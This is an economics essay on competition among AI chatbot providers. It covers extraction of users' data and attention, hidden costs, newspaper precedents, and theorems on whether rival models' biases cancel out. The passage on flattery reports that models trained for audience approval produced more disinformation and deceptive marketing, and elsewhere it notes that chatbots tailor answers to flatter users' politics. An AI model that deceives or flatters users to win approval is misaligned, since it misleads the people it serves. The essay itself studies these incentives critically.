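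Customers don't have such a range of tastes about many commercial terms. Economists call a difference between products horizontal when people disagree about which is best, as with politics or cider, and vertical when everyone agrees, as with quality. Some people want a left-wing chatbot and some a right-wing one, but hardly anybody wants a chatbot to waste more of their time or spread their data more widely. Extraction is therefore less like a position on a line than like a price, which every customer wants to be lower.

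### An example with extraction as the price

The following example is new. It borrows d'Aspremont and his colleagues' line with squared costs but comes from none of the papers discussed here.

Two free chatbots sit at opposite ends of a political line that runs from 0 to 1, and users are spread evenly along it. A user at *x* is worse off by *t* times the squared distance to the chatbot they choose, where *t* measures political loyalty, or how much people mind using a chatbot whose politics differ from their own. The first chatbot extracts *e*₁ from each of its users and the second extracts *e*₂, measured by the user's loss. Each unit extracted earns the provider one unit of profit.

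Users don't see all of this cost. When they choose, they count only a share *s* of it, where *s* = 1 means they see everything and *s* = 0.5 means they see half. The user who finds the two chatbots equally good is at the point *x* where:

*s e*₁ + *t x*² = *s e*₂ + *t*(1 − *x*)²

Expanding the last square and cancelling *t x*² from both sides gives:

*x* = 1/2 + *s*(*e*₂ − *e*₁) / 2*t*

Everyone to the left of this point uses the first chatbot, so *x* is also its share of users and its profit is *e*₁ times *x*. A small increase in *e*₁ earns more from each user but loses some users. The two effects balance when the derivative of the profit is zero:

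1/2 + *s*(*e*₂ − 2*e*₁) / 2*t* = 0

The second provider faces the same problem, so in equilibrium *e*₁ = *e*₂ = *e*. Substituting this leaves 1/2 = *s e* / 2*t*, and therefore:

*e* = *t* / *s*

| Political loyalty | Users see the full cost (*s* = 1) | Users see half of it (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *t* = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *t* = 4 | 4 | 8 |

Halving what users can see doubles extraction, and so does doubling their political loyalty. Neither provider gains by undercutting the other. For example, if *t* = 2 and *s* = 1, both providers take 2 from each user, have half the market and earn 1. If one of them halved its extraction to 1, it would attract three quarters of the users but earn only 0.75, because too few users would switch to a provider further from their politics to make up for the lower extraction.

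Both providers would like to take more if they could do so without losing users, so no mix of their interests includes the user's wish that they take less. The market alignment condition addresses this problem.

In the left-hand column, users see the full cost and put up with it because the other chatbot's politics would bother them more. The strict definition of extraction covers only what users wouldn't give if they saw the full cost, which is the difference between the two columns. That difference rises from 2 when *t* = 2 to 4 when *t* = 4, so stronger loyalty makes hidden costs worse even under this narrower definition.

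The result holds even if extraction is inefficient. If a provider earned only a tenth of what the user lost, the tenth would cancel out of the equations and *e* would still be *t*/*s*. A company might therefore impose a large loss on its users for a small gain.

Extraction falls as the chatbots get closer together. If they were only a quarter of the line apart, on either side of the centre, it would fall to a quarter of *t*/*s*. Grok's and ChatGPT's answers are probably closer together than their brands suggest. But people choose based on the distance they perceive, and most have never seen a test of either chatbot.

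Chinese chatbots offer a rough check on whether politics is the main reason extraction stays high. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi must all respect the same official doctrine, so political loyalty gives none of them much protection from the others. If politics were the main reason, their terms should be unusually good, but they were average or worse in Incogni's privacy ranking. That counts against giving politics too large a role, though Incogni studied the terms offered abroad, and habit or better technology can also keep users loyal.

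### Why nobody tells the customers

The example treats *s* as fixed, but a provider with better terms would seem to have a strong incentive to raise it by telling its rival's users what they are giving up.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this may not work. A shrouded attribute is something about a product that the seller hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. Printer makers, for instance, advertise the printer and not the ink. In one survey the paper cites, only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine. In another, half of British bank customers had no information about their own bank's charges.

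Gabaix and Laibson's main example is a hotel. A room costs Hilton $100 to provide, but Hilton advertises it at $80 and makes up the other $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which guests don't think about when they book. A rival called Transparent charges $100 and gives the extras away. Transparent could warn Hilton's guests about the extras, but a guest who heeds the warning can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and eating elsewhere. If that inconvenience is worth $10, staying at Hilton costs the guest $90 in all, still less than Transparent's $100. Even if advertising is free, the warning loses Hilton money without winning Transparent any customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

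In their model, sellers can keep hiding the charge if the share of unaware customers is larger than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the most the seller can charge for them. Here that threshold is $10 divided by $20, or half. If three quarters of guests were unaware, competition would push the room price to $85. The total cost would be $105 for unaware guests and $95 for informed ones, including the $10 cost of avoiding the extras, so unaware guests would subsidise informed ones.

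A training opt-out works much like Hilton's phone. Someone who learns that ChatGPT trains on chats can turn the setting off in a minute and keep a good free service, which other people's data helps to improve. If Proton campaigned about training on chats, it might lead more people to turn off OpenAI's setting than to move to Lumo. Google makes opting out less attractive, because Gemini users who refuse training also lose their chat history.

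Users can't switch off some things, such as human review of flagged chats. Gabaix and Laibson use the term "surcharge" for a similarly unavoidable charge, and they find that firms will hide surcharges as long as some customers are unaware of them.

Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign against adverts is a possible counter-example, since it may have helped to raise Claude's downloads. The hotel story suggests why a warning might have worked here. ChatGPT's users had to accept fewer messages or pay to avoid the adverts, while Claude's free version had none, so Anthropic was like a Transparent that charged no more than Hilton.

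In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hidden hotel charges do not raise the industry's profits, because competition returns the money to customers through cheaper rooms. In the chatbot example with *t* and *s*, however, the providers keep the money because the price is already zero. Real chatbots are probably somewhere in between. A company can't easily charge less than nothing, but it can spend what it earns from users' data and attention on a better free model or a higher message limit.

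Customers also learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer bank charges the longer they have been with a bank. But new customers keep arriving, and companies keep inventing new charges to hide. A chatbot user who learned in 2024 to turn off training on their conversations may not have noticed when companies added memory.

### What happened to newspapers

Newspapers are the closest precedent for chatbots sold on their politics. They too had owners with opinions, customers who liked to be agreed with, and advertisers who paid much of the cost. Economists have found some forces that make newspapers differ from each other and others that make them alike.

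*Press advertising and the ascent of the 'Pensée Unique'* (Jaskold Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac, 2001) models editors who first choose their newspaper's politics, then its price and finally its advertising rate. (*Pensée unique*, "single thought", is a French term for stifling political consensus.) Without advertising, the newspapers would stay apart to avoid a price war, as the two shops do. Advertising makes each extra reader worth more, so in several cases the editors move towards the centre and sell "tasteless political messages" to a larger audience.

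The result is theoretical, and in a follow-up, *Press Advertising and the Political Differentiation of Newspapers*, Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac (2002) concluded only that advertising "may" have this effect. *The Media and Advertising* describes a trade-off in which the media may be too extreme when advertisers' demand is weak and may all end up alike when it is strong.

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014), in *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, studied data on 1,338 American daily newspapers in 1924. Most papers then had a current or past tie to one of the two main parties. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics. In towns where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold about 10% more relative to Democratic ones.

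Newspaper owners knew that politics could set them apart from a competitor. The publisher James Scripps said in 1879 that a Democratic paper could succeed where a Republican one already existed, but that a copy of an existing paper had never succeeded. His brother E. W. Scripps ran a chain of nominally independent papers that stressed Republican ideas where the established paper was Democratic, and vice versa.

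The data show the same behaviour on a larger scale. Gentzkow and his colleagues compared the second newspaper to open in each town with the second in a similar town 100 to 400 kilometres away, close enough to share its politics but too far for the papers to compete.

| First paper in town | Second paper in the same town was Republican | Second paper in the similar town was Republican |
|---|---|---|
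| Republican | 51% | 64% |
| Democratic | 48% | 31% |

The last column shows how much local taste influenced a new paper's politics. Within the same town, that influence almost disappeared, because a new paper also had a reason to differ from the existing one. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for local voting, a new paper was 28 percentage points less likely to choose the Republicans if its established rival was Republican rather than Democratic. They conclude that competition considerably increased political variety.

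In their model, advertising gives newspapers a reason to differ in their politics. Many households took more than one newspaper, and an advertiser gains less from reaching a household a second time. A newspaper could therefore charge advertisers more for readers who saw no other paper, and differing politically from its rivals helped it attract such readers. Most earlier models of media markets assumed that each person reads only one paper, which removes this reason to differ.

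Both effects could apply to chatbots. A company that shows adverts to everybody has good reason not to offend half the country, and Google, the largest advertising company among the chatbot makers, also has the most even-handed chatbot. That is only one case, and the Gemini app has no adverts yet. If adverts in chatbots become common and people use several chatbots, a smaller company might do better by attracting an audience that advertisers can't reach through ChatGPT.

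The newspaper evidence covers only politics. Gentzkow and his colleagues did not study whether Republican and Democratic papers treated their subscribers differently, so their findings can't confirm that rivals who differ on politics will match on everything else.

### Where chatbots depart from the models

Chatbots differ from shops and newspapers in at least four ways that bear on the theory's predictions. No one seems to have tested the effects of these differences, so what follows is reasoning from the models.

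First, most people pay nothing for a chatbot. Hotelling's merchants compete on price, but companies offering free chatbots have to compete on quality, message limits and how much of users' data or time they extract. They also have to pay for the computing power behind each free answer. If serving a user costs *m* and each unit of extraction earns the provider *k*, the equilibrium level of extraction in the example becomes *t*/*s* + *m*/*k*. A provider that is bad at making money from data or adverts therefore has to extract more to cover the same cost.

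People can also use several chatbots at once, much as households in 1924 took several newspapers. If a conservative asks Grok about immigration and Claude about a spreadsheet, political loyalty protects Grok from competition only on political questions. That should make providers compete harder on everything else. Two or three companies, rather than one, may also hold personal information about the same person. Memory discourages people from dividing their questions this way, because it is more convenient to use a chatbot that already has details about their job and family than to repeat them to another.

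The models also assume that every customer gets the same product, whereas ChatGPT and Grok both adapt their answers to the user's politics. If each chatbot could move to wherever its user stands, little political distance would remain between them, and extraction should fall under the formula. Flattery could therefore make the market more competitive but the answers less truthful. A provider might also vary how much it extracts, such as by showing more adverts to the users least likely to leave. Hotelling noted that sellers who can treat customers differently may exploit some of them while competing fiercely for others. If providers did this in the example with *t* = 2 and *s* = 1, users at the political extremes would still lose 2, those halfway to the centre would lose 1 and those at the centre would lose nothing, so the average loss would fall by half.

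Finally, some owners want more than profit. Gentzkow and his colleagues judged that commercial motives probably outweighed political ones for newspapers by the 1920s. That is harder to assume of Musk or Torba. An owner with political motives may maintain a chatbot's political position even if it loses money.

An owner who wants influence also has a reason to treat users well, because better terms would bring the owner's message a larger audience. Some press barons ran newspapers at a loss, and a rich owner could similarly afford to run a chatbot with no adverts and no training on chats, but Musk has not done this with Grok.

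## Can competition protect users where all providers want the same thing?

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that when competing providers have suitably different biases, a user can do almost as well as with a model perfectly aligned with the user's interests, even if the providers don't share those interests. Their condition is plausible for political slant, where rivals pull in opposite directions, but it fails for extraction, because every provider would like to extract more from its users.

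### Biases that cancel

The main example is a doctor who can consult several medical chatbots, each owned by a drug company. Every company wants patients to recover, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs, so none of the chatbots is trustworthy by itself. But each drug has only one manufacturer, and the companies' biases cancel out when averaged.

Suppose three companies each value a prescription at its medical benefit, plus 0.3 if the drug is theirs. The average of their values is the medical benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

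This works only if all the relevant companies take part and every option has a company behind it. No company sells rest, so if the best treatment is no drug at all, every company has a reason to have its chatbot argue against rest, and the average favours any drug over rest by 0.1. Extraction has the same problem, since no provider profits from taking less.

### The condition and the guarantee

The version of the model closest to today's market has four steps:

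1. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, which covers the trained model and any rules and filters around it.
2. The user compares the chatbots and picks the one that serves them best.
3. The user talks to that chatbot and acts on what they learn.
4. The user and all the providers benefit or lose from the result, including the providers that the user did not pick.

Let *u* be the value of a result to the user and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ its value to each of the *k* providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The market alignment condition requires weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every possible result:

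|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

So *ε* is the largest error of the best weighted fit. In every Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own chatbot, the user is guaranteed at least what a perfectly aligned model would give, minus 2*ε*.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user's current result is more than 2*ε* worse for them than their ideal. Any provider could then start conversing as a perfectly aligned model would, and the user would pick it. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so each one values the current result at least as highly as the user's ideal. The weighted mix of their values must then also be at least as high for the current result as for the ideal. But the mix can exceed the user's own value for the current result by at most *ε*, and fall short of the user's value for the ideal by at most *ε*. The user is therefore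 at most 2*ε* worse off, which contradicts the assumption.

The weights in the argument can't be negative, because a negative weight would reverse a provider's preference. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a user who wants the opposite of what every provider wants.

For different biases to protect users, the providers must also respond to each other. In a second example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer claims innocence for every innocent client and for half the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge will still believe the claim. The judge then gets the verdict right two thirds of the time, the same as if they convicted everyone. When the lawyers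 take each other into account, the judge gets it right every time in equilibrium.

The condition might also hold if every developer tried to build an aligned model and their errors were random and independent, because such errors average out, though this could take many developers. By the paper's formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 independent models would be enough to bring *ε* down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough if the weights were chosen carefully, but no choice of weights can remove an error that all the models share, such as a tendency to flatter.

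### Adding extraction

The following example is new and comes from neither of Collina's papers. Two providers compete for one user. Each result has a quality *q* from 0 to 1, an amount of extraction *e* from 0 to 1, and a political slant *p* from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The values are:

- Left-wing provider: (*q* + *e*)/3 + (1 − *p*)/6
- Right-wing provider: (*q* + *e*)/3 + (1 + *p*)/6
- User: (*q* − *e* + 1)/3

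Both providers want quality and extraction, and they disagree only about slant. The user wants quality without extraction and doesn't mind the slant. In the paper, a provider influences only what the user learns, while here it sets the result directly, but the proof works the same way.

| Result | Left-wing provider | Right-wing provider | Average of providers | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers, no extraction, left slant | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
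| Good answers, no extraction, right slant | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Good answers, full extraction, left slant | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Good answers, full extraction, right slant | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

The average of the providers' values is (*q* + *e*)/3 + 1/6. Averaging cancels the slant, as it did the drug companies' biases, but *e* raises this average while lowering the user's value. The average minus the user's value is 2*e*/3 − 1/6, which runs from −1/6 without extraction to 1/2 with full extraction. Adding a constant can centre that range on zero but can't narrow it, which leaves an error of up to half its width, or 1/3. Weighting the providers unequally wouldn't reduce this error and would bring the slant back.

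The best result for the user is worth 2/3, so the guarantee is 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0. A useless chatbot that extracted as much as possible would also leave the user with 0, so the theorem guarantees no protection here. Ignoring the providers and guessing that every result is worth 1/3 to the user would give a maximum error no larger than that of the best weighted mix.

Without *e*, the user's value is (*q* + 1)/3 and the providers' average is *q*/3 + 1/6. Adding 1/6 to the providers' average makes the two equal, so *ε* is 0 and the guarantee is the full 2/3. In the version with extraction, adding twenty more providers, however varied their politics, would not improve the guarantee if all of them wanted more extraction.

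### Many users with different values

Assuming a single user greatly simplifies a market in which people disagree about politics and religion. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users. It compares providers that can treat each user differently, as chatbots with accounts and memory can, with providers that must offer everyone the same AI model. Open-weight models belong in the second group because everybody downloads the same file.

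If a version of the market alignment condition holds for each user, personalisation gets every user close to what an aligned provider could offer with the information the providers share. A provider can make a better offer to a poorly served user without changing what anyone else gets. The researchers compare this to an older result about prices, in which firms compete harder when they can set a separate price for each customer.

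Uniform models can fail every user under the same condition. Suppose Ann and Ben both need to know the same fact. One provider would gain a little if Ann learned it but lose more if Ben did, and the reverse is true for the other provider. With a uniform model, a provider must tell both or neither, so both providers withhold the fact. With personalisation, the first provider would tell Ann and the second would tell Ben.

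Competition can still protect users of uniform models under a stronger condition. Some group of providers must have values that are weighted sums of the users' values, again with no negative weights, and each user must matter to at least one of them. These providers must also be able to tell users everything relevant they know, or have enough rounds of conversation to find out who they are talking to. A provider that profits from extraction fails this condition too.

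In this model, personalisation helps users get answers that suit their values. The result is awkward for anyone who cares about privacy, because a provider has to know something about a user to tailor its chatbot to them, which in practice gives companies a reason to collect more data.

### What the survey tests can detect

Both papers check whether a mix of models can match people's opinions. The second uses the Pew Research Center's American surveys from 2017, on gender and health, and from 2021, on the economy and democracy. Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. An answer's value to a group was the share of the group's members who chose it, and its value to a model was the probability that the model gave it.

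Weighted mixes matched the groups better than the best single model or a simple average did, and they improved with more models. The hardest groups to match generally had errors 5% to 20% above the average for their category. Among the political groups, "very conservative" respondents were consistently the hardest to match.

The data on models date from 2023 or earlier, so they include neither Grok nor Arya. A chatbot that reliably gave conservative answers might well reduce the error for very conservative people, which would be a benefit of a politically varied market. It is unclear whether Arya would do this, because its test results are inconsistent.

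These tests can't detect a shared commercial interest. A model's answer to a question about the economy doesn't show how long its maker keeps conversations or whether it sells adverts. If every company in the study wanted to keep all its users' chats forever, the results would be the same. A good fit is therefore evidence for the version of the example without *e*, but not for or against the version with it.

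The tests also measure average error, but the theorem's guarantee depends on the worst error. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient.

### One restrained provider

The extended model offers some hope that competition can protect users from extraction, because the condition has to hold for only some of the providers, whatever the others want. A single provider that shares the user's interests is enough, but the guarantee is then only as good as what that provider can offer.

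Suppose a third provider joins the example and dislikes extraction as much as the user does, but has a weaker model whose quality can't exceed 0.7. Its best offer is worth (0.7 + 1)/3, or about 0.57, to the user. The two stronger providers have to match that to keep the user, so even with perfect quality they can extract at most 0.3.

A restrained chatbot could protect even people who never use it, by being available as an alternative. How much data its rivals can take depends on how much better their models are. Lumo and Confer, the privacy-focused chatbots that run open-weight models, could limit what ChatGPT takes if open models stay close to the best commercial ones. But users would also have to know about them and consider data use when they compare chatbots.

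### Why rivals might undercut each other

Even without a restrained provider, users can still do well when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient for a good result but not necessary. In small simulations by Collina and colleagues, with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the guarantee and usually better.

Competition between ordinary shops gives good reason for optimism. All shops would like to charge more, so no combination of their interests includes the customer's interest in low prices. They still undercut each other, because each shop earns only from its own customers. Chatbot providers compete for attention and data in a similar way. xAI gains nothing from an evening that someone spends talking to ChatGPT, so it has a reason to offer that person better terms.

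The theorem leaves this out because its providers benefit from a result even if the user got it from a rival. That assumption is realistic for politics, since an owner who wants voters to oppose immigration gains when they do, whichever chatbot persuaded them. It is much less realistic for extraction, and changing it changes the example's outcome. The table assumes each provider settles on one definite offer.

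| Do the providers disagree about slant? | Who benefits from the result? | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both providers | 2/3 |
| No | Both providers | Anything from 1/3 to 2/3 |
| No | Only the provider the user picks | 2/3 |

When the providers disagree about slant, each will give up a little extraction to win the user and impose its own politics. They keep undercutting each other until no extraction is left, so the user gets the best possible result, although the guarantee was 0. If the providers have no political differences and both benefit no matter which one the user chooses, neither gains by extracting less, and full extraction can persist. If only the chosen provider benefits, they again undercut each other until no extraction is left.

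Political rivalry therefore protects the user commercially in this example, whereas political loyalty let both providers extract more in the earlier one. The results differ because this user doesn't care about slant and will switch for the smallest improvement. Real users probably fall between this user and the loyal one, and real providers have computing costs to cover, so extraction is unlikely to fall to zero.

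Anthropic has already competed by taking less from users, using its promise to keep adverts out of Claude to attract customers from ChatGPT. Such competition can limit other kinds of extraction only if users can see what a provider takes, dislike it when they choose a provider, and are able to switch.

### Whether users see it

Users can easily see adverts, but not whether a provider trains on their chats. In a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of American adults, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, 9to5Mac reported. Once they knew, 58% were uncomfortable with it. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo, which sells a private chatbot, ran the survey itself and did not weight the answers of its 1,944 respondents, who came from an online panel. The exact percentages may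 be off, but it is hard to see how providers could compete on a practice that about half their users don't know about.

Competition can make people worse off when they can't check what providers tell them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that compares recommendations from rival platforms on a user's behalf. If the assistant doesn't keep track of which platforms exaggerate, there is an equilibrium in which every platform describes its product as perfect and the assistant can only choose at random. Suppose the user's original platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is worth 1 and eight others are worth nothing. A random choice among the ten is worth 0.15 on average, so the user would have done better to stay with the original platform.

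The assistant can compare each product with its description and discount future claims from platforms that exaggerate. Zheng and colleagues show that this can restore the benefit of competition, but the number of interactions needed grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In their test on Amazon data, this approach helped correct exaggeration, but the user still did worse on average than on the original platform.

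Learning from experience is harder still with chatbots. A person can tell after a week whether a chatbot writes good emails, but they may never find out whether an employee read their conversation about a divorce or whether the provider used it to train its next model. Rivals could warn them, as DuckDuckGo did, but Gabaix and Laibson explain why such warnings may not win customers.

### Whether users dislike it when they choose

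People may know how much of their time each chatbot takes and still choose the one that takes more. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, modelled platforms that earn money from attention and can lower the quality of their services to make them more addictive. In the model, consumers prefer to join less addictive platforms, but once they have joined several, they spend more time on the more addictive ones.

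Competition has two opposite effects on how addictive platforms are. Because people have alternatives, a platform has to be less addictive to persuade them to join. But once they have joined several, each platform gains by being more addictive than the others, because it can take time from them. When people have little time to spare, the second effect can be stronger, and more competition then makes the services worse. When people have plenty of time, a monopolist's platform would be very addictive, and competition makes the services better.

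This matters because many people use more than one chatbot. Once someone has joined both Grok and ChatGPT, neither company can attract them by being less addictive, and the two compete for their time instead. Ichihashi and Kim's model also assumes that users know how addictive each platform is before joining, which many don't. They find that limiting people's usage can reduce addictiveness. Platforms that earn only from a fixed price have no reason to be addictive, which is an argument for subscriptions, though consumers are sometimes better off with platforms that compete for attention.

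Competition can also reduce one kind of extraction while increasing another. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives the example of a rival app that switches to extremely addictive content. Instagram might respond by showing fewer adverts to win back people's time. That would look like a benefit of competition to a user who counted only the adverts, but Instagram could end up with more usage than before.

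Flattery is a harder case because people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them, so competition for their approval pushes providers to flatter them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. Real people might be harder to fool than simulated audiences, but the models learned to deceive because it won approval.

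### Whether users can leave

ChatGPT's share of Americans' chatbot questions fell in 2026, which is good evidence that people switch between chatbots, or at least divide their questions among several. Most chatbots are free to try. But a chatbot's memory of its users and their political loyalty both make them less likely to leave for a rival with better terms.

A newcomer with better terms may have a worse product. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) studies platforms that improve by learning from their users' data. The quality each person gets then depends on how many others use the same platform, and competition no longer reliably benefits users. A provider that doesn't train its chatbot on conversations gives up some of that improvement, though it can still use open-weight models that other companies have trained.

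Collina's model also assumes that providers commit to their offer before users choose. That is reasonable for a trained model, which takes months and a lot of money to replace, but less so for a privacy policy, which a company can rewrite quickly. Anthropic, for example, changed its default on using Claude users' chats for training in 2025.
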